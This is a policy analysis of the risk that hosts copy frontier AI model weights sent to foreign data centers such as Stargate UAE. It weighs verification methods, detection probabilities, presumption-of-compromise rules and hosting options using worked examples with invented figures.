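Researchers have also proposed ways for states to verify international agreements on AI, most of which concern chips and the work they do. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, although most of the methods they discuss would need years of research.

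If the cameras fail for a day, a recount will show whether a chip is missing but not whether a file was copied. The security of weights is therefore harder to verify than the location of chips, even if the same cameras and guards protect both.

Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to monitor how states use finished models by keeping the weights inside a data center and watching that center closely. This method can verify use only if the weights are secure. If somebody has taken a copy elsewhere, inspectors could watch the original center perfectly and still miss most of what the model was doing.

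*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices outside them (network taps and instruments such as power meters). The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers that rely on people are available sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

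The framework covers work that uses thousands of chips for months. Copying weights uses almost no computing power, so the technical layers would have little to measure. The human layers would probably be weaker too, because whistleblowing depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Two or three people could copy a drive, far fewer than the large staff a secret training project needs.

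Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) reach a similarly mixed conclusion in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states can't verify rules about the computations in data centers today, but could after five years of serious effort. They are less hopeful about agreements in which one state gives another knowledge or resources. Such agreements depend mainly on whether the recipient can credibly show that it won't use what it receives against the sender, and they expect better technology to improve this only slightly. Sending weights to a foreign host raises much the same problem, since the host might later misuse them.

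### Estimating the chance of detection

Suppose an owner thinks there is a 20% chance that a host will copy the weights, and that the monitoring would catch 90% of copies. If the record stays clean, the formula for a clean inspection gives a probability of a copy of 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2.4%. That is a large improvement for one host, but an owner with ten such hosts, all independent, would have about a 22% chance that at least one of them held a copy.

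The 90% is an estimate, and if the real figure were 60%, the probability of a copy after a clean record would be about 9%. The real figure can't be calculated from past thefts, because the count leaves out those the monitors missed.

A better method is to hire a team to attempt thefts and see how many the monitors catch. If the monitors catch 30 out of 30, the owner can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of attempts of that kind. Showing a 99% catch rate with the same confidence would take 299 attempts, all caught. Even then, the result covers only the methods the team tried. Cankaya points out that an attacker can practise on a replica of the monitoring system and delay the theft until it has a method that works reliably.

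The possibility that the host has found a weakness in the monitoring can account for most of the remaining risk. Suppose the owner is 90% sure that the monitors catch 99% of thefts, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the host has found a weakness, in which case they would catch only 10%. The average detection rate is again about 90%, and a clean record again leaves a 2.4% probability of a copy. But about nine-tenths of that probability comes from the case where the host has found a weakness, and further clean years would do little to reduce that part, as with any blind spot.

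Assurance also depends on how inspectors respond to alarms. Equipment breaks down, and Cankaya warns that an inspector who treated every fault as theft would soon wreck the agreement. But a host that knows this can disguise a theft as a fault. If the monitors raise an alarm for 95% of thefts and the inspector dismisses one in five of those alarms as a malfunction, only 76% of thefts are detected. If the record then shows no confirmed theft, the probability that a copy exists is nearly 6%. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate anomalies, after enough testing to know which faults are common.

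Monitoring may also make a host less likely to try. Cankaya argues that a state will not cheat if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds what it expects to gain. This argument is plausible for a host that depends on the owner's business, but weaker for a state that expects a stolen model to be worth more than the contract, since one theft gives it a working copy permanently.

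### A ladder of assurance

The table sets out six kinds of evidence that an owner might get, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What the owner still has to assume | Effect of a break in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's declaration | The host says it made no copy | The host is honest and knows what its staff did | None, because there was no custody to break |
| Single inspection | The inspector found no copy that day | No copy is elsewhere, and the records are genuine | The inspection can't show what happened during the break |
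| Repeated inspections | The inspector found no copy on any visit | Nobody made a copy between visits and hid it | Every interval between visits is a break |
| Sealed equipment | Nobody opened the sealed machines | The seals work, and the weights can't get out while the machines stay closed | A broken seal shows that someone opened a machine, but not what they did |
| Continuous monitoring that the owner controls | Nobody copied the weights by a monitored route | The monitors cover every route, and the people running them are loyal | The claim fails for all weights that were on site |
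| Weights never exposed in usable form | Any copy the host has is unreadable | The hardware, keys and encryption hold, now and later | The claim survives only if the hardware withstood whatever the host did |

A declaration is weak evidence, but a written list of drives gives inspectors something to check. Inspections mainly protect against carelessness and dishonest employees, since a host that wants to deceive the inspector can prepare for each visit.

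Seals provide some evidence of what happened between visits, but laboratory tests give little reason to trust them against a host that can practise on identical seals. They are more useful when watched by a camera that the owner controls, because the host then has to defeat both the seal and the camera without anyone noticing.

Continuous monitoring is the first kind of evidence in the table that directly supports the claim that nobody copied the weights. It requires the owner to have people in the building, or at least instruments that the host can't reach without being seen. The owner also has to trust those people, because a host that bribes one guard may be able to create an unrecorded gap in the monitoring. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues insist on two people at a time, and Cankaya suggests guards of diverse backgrounds.

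Companies already advertise the strongest form of protection. NVIDIA describes a design in which a model's developer "retains exclusive control" of the weights on a customer's premises. Irregular, a security company that published a white paper with Anthropic, says protected hardware lets the parties confirm that a program does not copy or leak confidential data. Both claims depend on the kind of protected hardware that researchers have defeated in the laboratory.

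The two strongest forms of evidence work best together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a host has a 10% chance of reaching the hardware unnoticed, and a 50% chance of extracting the weights if it does. With both protections, an attempt would succeed 5% of the time, compared with 50% if the host had the same hardware to itself. The calculation assumes that the host has to get past the guards before it can attack the chip. A software-only attack such as Fabricked needs no visit to the machine, so the guards and cameras would not detect it.

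## What the limit means for hosting frontier models abroad

A model's owner can cancel a hosting contract or take back its servers, but it cannot recall a copy of the weights and may never learn that one exists. It therefore has to decide whether to accept this risk before it sends the weights. American AI companies now face this decision in the Gulf, where they and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are building one of the largest AI data center projects outside the United States.

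### The decision before the weights leave

In its simplest form, the decision compares what hosting would bring in with what it would lose on average. Hosting pays if:

benefit > probability of a copy × loss from a copy

The break-even probability is the benefit divided by the loss. Suppose, to use invented figures, that hosting a new model abroad would bring in $0.5 billion and that an unauthorized copy would cost $20 billion. The break-even probability is then 2.5%, so an owner should send the weights if it thinks the chance of a copy is 1%, but not if it thinks the chance is 5%.

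The formula uses the probability of a copy at the time of sending, which later inspections don't change. In the earlier example of monitored custody, that probability was 20%. A clean record lowered it to about 2.4%, just under the break-even figure, but this can't justify sending the weights because the record comes only afterward. If owners sent weights to 100 such hosts, 20 would copy them, whether or not the monitors noticed, at a cost of $400 billion against $50 billion in benefits.

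Catching a host that copied a model's weights is still useful, because the owner can stop sending it newer models and prepare for misuse of the copied one. A clean record is some reason to trust a host with the next model, although a patient host may behave well until a more valuable model arrives.

Deterrence can justify sending the weights, because it makes the host less likely to copy them in the first place. Suppose a host expects to gain $5 billion from a copy and to lose $10 billion if the owner finds out. Copying then pays only if the host puts the chance of getting caught below 50%. If deterrence cut the probability of a copy from 20% to 2%, the owner in the example could send the weights. However, the threat won't deter a host that has found a way to copy them undetected, and the owner has to be willing to impose the penalty on evidence short of proof.

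The people who would gain from hosting are not always those who would bear the losses from a theft. If a stolen copy cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $15 billion, the company would break even at a 10% probability of theft, four times the figure for society as a whole. This is a reason for governments to have a say in whether models are hosted abroad.

### How the answer changes with the model's age

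A stolen copy loses value as the model ages, because anyone can eventually download something just as good. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI compares this capability gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

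*How far behind are open models*, by the team behind the AI benchmark WeirdML, reports a longer lag. For a series of scores on each of 17 benchmarks, it measures how long after the first closed model an open model reached the same score. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are harder to train for. The team suspects the lag is longer still on real work but calls this speculation. These figures cover only closed models that open models have already matched. An owner needs to know how long open models will take to match the model it is about to send, which nobody can measure yet.

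Part of the loss from a stolen copy disappears once open models catch up, because the owner no longer has a commercial lead over them. The risk of misuse can last longer, because a thief can remove the model's safety training and use the copy for purposes such as hacking for as long as it remains useful.

Suppose that $15 billion of the $20 billion loss is the commercial lead, which shrinks steadily to zero as open models catch up, and that the other $5 billion is misuse, which doesn't shrink. If the benefit stays at $0.5 billion, the break-even probabilities are:

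| Age of the model when the owner sends it | Open models trail by 4 months | Open models trail by 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| New | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 months | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 4 months | 10% | 3.8% |
| 6 months | 10% | 5.0% |
| 9 months | 10% | 10% |

These figures overstate the benefit of waiting, because customers will usually pay less for an older model. If a six-month-old model brought in only $0.25 billion, the break-even probability would be 5% with a four-month lag. With a nine-month lag it would be 2.5%, the same as for a new model, so waiting would gain nothing.

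The constant figure for misuse is also a simplification, because a stolen model adds little danger once people can do the same harm with an open one. But an average over many benchmarks can hide one skill, such as finding flaws in software, in which the closed model is still far ahead. An owner should therefore test the dangerous skills separately before treating an old model as safe to send abroad.

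### Rules that presume compromise

Other fields have dealt with secrets that someone may have copied without leaving evidence. Some use a *presumption of compromise*, treating a secret as lost once custody is broken unless someone shows otherwise.

American hospitals and health insurers work under such a rule, 45 CFR 164.402. According to the text in eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions*, forbidden access to a patient's health information counts as a breach unless the organisation demonstrates a "low probability" of compromise. It has to consider at least:

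1. what the information is and how easily it could identify the patient;
2. who received or used it;
3. whether that person actually acquired or viewed it;
4. how far the organisation has reduced the risk since.

The rule makes an exception if the organisation believes in good faith that the recipient could not reasonably have kept the information. The duty to notify patients covers only "unsecured" information, which excludes properly encrypted data. An earlier version of the rule used a "significant risk of harm" standard, which, according to the law firm Verrill, seems to have given organisations more room to avoid notification than the regulators intended.

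The rules for website security are stricter. A website proves its identity with a private key, and a certificate company vouches for that key. Under a ballot of the CA/Browser Forum (2018), an industry body that sets rules for website certificates, a key is compromised if an unauthorized person "has had access to it", even if nobody shows that the person copied it. DigiCert, a certificate company, says the issuer must then revoke the certificate within 24 hours.

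The American military has a less automatic procedure for its encryption keys. DCSA's *COMSEC Access Briefing 2021* (2021), a guide for people who handle such material, warns that a loss of information "may never be detected". For that reason, the safeguards cover the material from its creation to its disposal. The US Air Force's *Reporting COMSEC Incidents* (1995) set up procedures for reporting incidents to the National Security Agency. But under the official definition reproduced in NIST's *COMSEC insecurity*, an incident becomes an "insecurity" only after investigators determine that it put the material at risk. The authorities can still replace the keys while they investigate, as they did within hours of the EP-3's landing in China.

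An owner who suspects that keys or certificates have been compromised can easily replace them. Nobody can revoke a set of weights, so assuming a compromise can't protect a model that is already lost, though it can stop the owner from treating a doubtful site as safe and sending it the next model.

A rule for weights would first need a list of events that trigger it, such as a missing drive, an unescorted visitor or a gap in the monitoring. The permitted gap would have to be very short, because the most compressed version of Mistral's Large 4 takes about three minutes to send over a 10 gigabit-per-second link. The host could rebut the presumption only with records that it could not have altered. One factor in the health rule is whether anyone actually acquired the information, and with weights, usually nobody can establish that. The assessment would therefore depend mostly on who had access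 and whether the weights were readable at the time. A site that held only encrypted weights and never had the key could be exempt.

The health rule lets the organisation that lost the data judge the risk itself. An AI company and its host would each have a strong motive to find that the risk was low, so someone independent of both should decide. The rule would also need a number, because people could interpret "low probability" very differently, and in the hosting example 2% would be tolerable but 5% would not.

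If nobody could rebut the presumption that the weights had been copied, the owner would have to change its keys, inform its government, and plan as though its rivals had the model. It would send nothing newer to the site until custody was secure again. Many gaps in custody will turn out to have innocent causes, such as power cuts or broken cameras, and harsh consequences would tempt staff to hide them. A gap could instead trigger a short automatic pause in new deliveries, with stronger measures after an investigation.

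### Stargate UAE and the July 2026 rule

The best-known test of these questions will be Stargate UAE, the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report from September, gives this phase a budget of $30 billion and a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt. The first 200 megawatts are due to start operating this year. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, leads the project. Larry Ellison, chairman of its partner Oracle, has said the finished site could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models.

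According to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), G42 is expected to own the site and run the buildings, while OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies operate the AI systems inside. If OpenAI runs its own models there, it owns the weights and G42 hosts them.

Chavez compared this with an earlier agreement between Microsoft and G42, under which Microsoft runs its own cloud system inside G42's data centers. The companies have a joint compliance committee, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. Microsoft has also considered a "vault-within-a-vault" to isolate the chips and model weights. As of October 2025, Stargate UAE had no equivalent agreement, and the two governments had not settled the detailed security conditions.

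In July 2026 the US Commerce Department made it much easier to equip such sites. Its rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets the Emirati government, G42 and G42's cloud division Core42 receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle, can also do so for their Emirati sites. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department decides otherwise. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep it.

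The rule covers chips, servers and many other goods, but doesn't mention model weights. It refers to an American export control officer in the UAE who works with the authorities to stop the diversion of sensitive goods. Such an officer could notice missing chips, but not a copied file.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) criticises the rule for dropping the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. It argues that the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, which may make weights harder to protect. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, takes the opposite view and has called some of the commentary inaccurate.

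Nobody seems to know what G42 would have to do to become an American company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reported on 4 November that export control experts had never seen such a requirement. G42 might have to register in an American state, sell a majority stake, or put its most sensitive parts under a separate board. It has reportedly held exploratory talks about a sale. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reported in July that Emirati officials expected American investors to own most of the company. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi was more likely to try to keep its current status than to restructure G42.

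American ownership could make it easier for US courts to demand G42's records or punish it for theft, but the Emirati government would still have power over the site because the building would still be in its territory. A new ownership structure would improve custody only if it changed who guards the building and who keeps the records.

The deadline may also deter theft to some extent. If G42 has to ask for renewed approval, it could lose future chips by stealing a model. But the chips already installed would keep working, and the US government would need at least some evidence of a theft before it refused the renewal.

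### When a site is damaged or abandoned

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes structural damage, power cuts, and water damage from the fire suppression systems. Just Security reported in July that Iranian missiles had hit Amazon sites in Bahrain again. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its Emirati zones, according to EnterpriseAM. None of these accounts suggests that anyone took model weights or other data from the damaged buildings.

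The strikes still show how an owner can lose custody of a site even when the host does nothing wrong. A power cut can disable the servers, cameras and door locks together. Firefighters, soldiers and repair crews have to enter quickly, and nobody can insist that two cleared guards escort each of them. The owner's staff may have to leave. Weeks later, a salvage company may remove the wreckage with no list of what was in it.

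An owner that can no longer reach its data can't assume that the data are gone. If the network and power fail, the owner can't use the server, but somebody who removes its drives can still read them. If a rack of 40 drives catches fire and the salvage crew returns 37, the fire may have destroyed the other three, but the owner can't prove it. Iraq likewise had trouble proving that it had destroyed weapons, because it had done so without witnesses.

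Encryption offers the best protection if the machines lose the key as soon as the power or monitoring fails, because it doesn't depend on guards staying at their posts. The owner should also keep an inventory outside the country to check recovered parts against. If anyone could have read the weights or the key after the guards left, the owner should presume the weights are compromised.

War risk also uses up part of the tolerable probability. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of an attack that forces an evacuation, and a 10% chance that somebody then gets a readable copy (both figures are invented). That adds 0.5% a year, or about 1.5% over a three-year contract, more than half of the 2.5% break-even figure.

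Reuters reported that the UAE is considering spreading the rest of the campus over several locations and building some facilities underground. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Spreading out the campus would limit the damage from any one missile, but the owner would have more sites to guard if each held a full set of weights. An underground site might be easier to guard, since it would probably have fewer entrances.

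### The arguments about hosting abroad

Yusuf Mahmood of RAND told the news site Transformer in late 2024 that companies should expect securing weights abroad to be "significantly harder". Konstantin Pilz, then at the Special Competitive Studies Project, thought it would be much easier for China to steal models trained abroad, partly because American intelligence agencies would be less able to prevent or investigate the theft. He added that a host country might not need to steal anything, since it could train models on its own chips and send them to China.

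Hosting weights abroad seems riskier than hosting them at home, but this is a judgement, because nobody has measured how often weights are stolen in either setting. Even with the same equipment and guards, a foreign site is subject to a government that can order people into the building and that the owner's own government can't easily investigate.

Supporters of hosting cite benefits that have little to do with any one model. Chavez argues that the Gulf projects tie the region to American technology instead of Chinese, open markets for American companies and bring in Gulf investment. Transformer reported the concern that refusing to sell chips could push Gulf states towards China. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that the region is becoming part of America's computing network and could serve places that sites in the United States can't reach.

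Energy is another argument for building abroad, though a less clear one than it was. In 2024, Transformer cited a forecast that AI data centers worldwide would need another 130 gigawatts by 2030, while total American generating capacity would grow by only about 30. Brookings notes that the United States now connects new sites to power faster than most countries, but that local opposition is delaying or blocking some of them. Just Security estimates that before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. Even assuming fairly modest delays and insurance costs, it expects the war to push returns in the UAE below those in the United States.

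Most of these benefits come from the chips, the buildings and the electricity. A Gulf site that ran older models would still use Gulf energy and American equipment. The case for sending the *newest* weights has to depend on the extra benefit they bring, which may be much smaller than the project's total benefit.

Brookings argues that whether to host frontier models abroad depends on which workloads go to which countries and under what conditions. Besides theft and physical attack, it worries about American dependence on the host and about local law. A government may be legally able to make companies disclose data, and guards and cameras are little use if the owner's local staff must obey. Brookings thinks none of these risks necessarily rules out hosting abroad. The August paper sets out questions for a nine-month project and doesn't yet say which workloads should go where. Google.org funds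 the project, and Google is one of the eight American companies approved under the July rule.

Domestic sites can't prove the absence of a copy either. RAND found in 2024 that nobody could yet withstand the most capable states, and an employee can steal weights in California too. The decision therefore depends on how much risk a foreign site adds. If there is already a 10% chance that the weights will leak at home, a leak abroad would add no loss in that 10% of cases, assuming that either leak would do the same damage. The break-even probability for the foreign site rises from 2.5% to 2.5% ÷ 0.9, or about 2.8%. Even with a 50% chance of a leak at home, it would rise only to 5%. Poor security at home makes foreign hosting somewhat easier to justify, but it is a better argument for improving that security.

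### Comparing the options

An owner has more choices than hosting its best model abroad or staying away. The table continues the example, again with invented figures.

| Option | Benefit | Loss from a copy at the site | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest weights at home and offer no service abroad | None | None | Not applicable |
| Keep them at home and serve foreign customers remotely | $0.3 billion | None | Not applicable |
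| Host a six-month-old model | $0.25 billion | $10 billion | 2.5% |
| Host a much smaller model | $0.2 billion | $2 billion | 10% |
| Host the newest model in a site the host controls | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | 2.5% |
| Host the newest model under owner-run custody | $0.4 billion | $20 billion | 2.0% |

With remote service, customers abroad send their questions to a data center in the owner's country. This avoids the custody problem because the weights stay in that country. The delay is often tolerable. Abu Dhabi is about 11,000 kilometres from Virginia, and light in a fibre covers the round trip in roughly 0.11 seconds, although real cable routes take longer. The delay matters little if the model needs several seconds to write an answer, but it matters more for live speech or controlling machines.

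However, remote service uses electricity and chips at home, so it doesn't help an owner that is short of either. It also requires the foreign customer to trust the owner with its data. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told EnterpriseAM that ordinary data already move abroad through the cloud, "but not the government data". A foreign ministry or army may therefore refuse a service that a bank would accept.

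Where remote service is possible, the benefit of hosting a model abroad is only what it adds over serving it remotely. In the example, hosting the newest model brings in only $0.2 billion more than remote service, so the break-even probability falls from 2.5% to 1%. An owner could also combine the two, keeping the newest model at home and hosting a small one abroad for work that can't leave the host country. A thief who copied the small model would get something much less valuable.

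Owner-run custody makes sense when customers need the newest model and can't use it remotely. It would combine the two strongest forms of evidence on the ladder of assurance. With the invented figures used there, an attempt to copy the weights succeeds 50% of the time if the host controls the site and 5% of the time if the owner does. If there is a 20% chance that the host will try, the probability of a copy is 10% in the host's custody and 1% in the owner's. That 1% is below the 2% break-even in the table, but remote service would still be better if customers would accept it. Owner-run hosting earns only $0.1 billion more than remote service, so the break-even for choosing it over remote service is 0.5%.

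A private contract may not be enough to keep a host government out. Estonia has a stronger arrangement with Luxembourg. According to EnterpriseAM, it has kept copies of core government databases there since 2019, in a data center that Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian permission. A similar agreement between governments could legally protect an AI company's site, but it could not physically stop a host that broke the agreement.

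Jesse Marks, who runs a research and advisory firm, told EnterpriseAM that it is "a big ask" for a country to host sensitive workloads it can't see. A Gulf government that has paid for the building may be particularly reluctant. If it refuses, the model's owner can still offer remote service or a smaller model, and should price any offer to place its newest weights there as though the host may end up with a copy.
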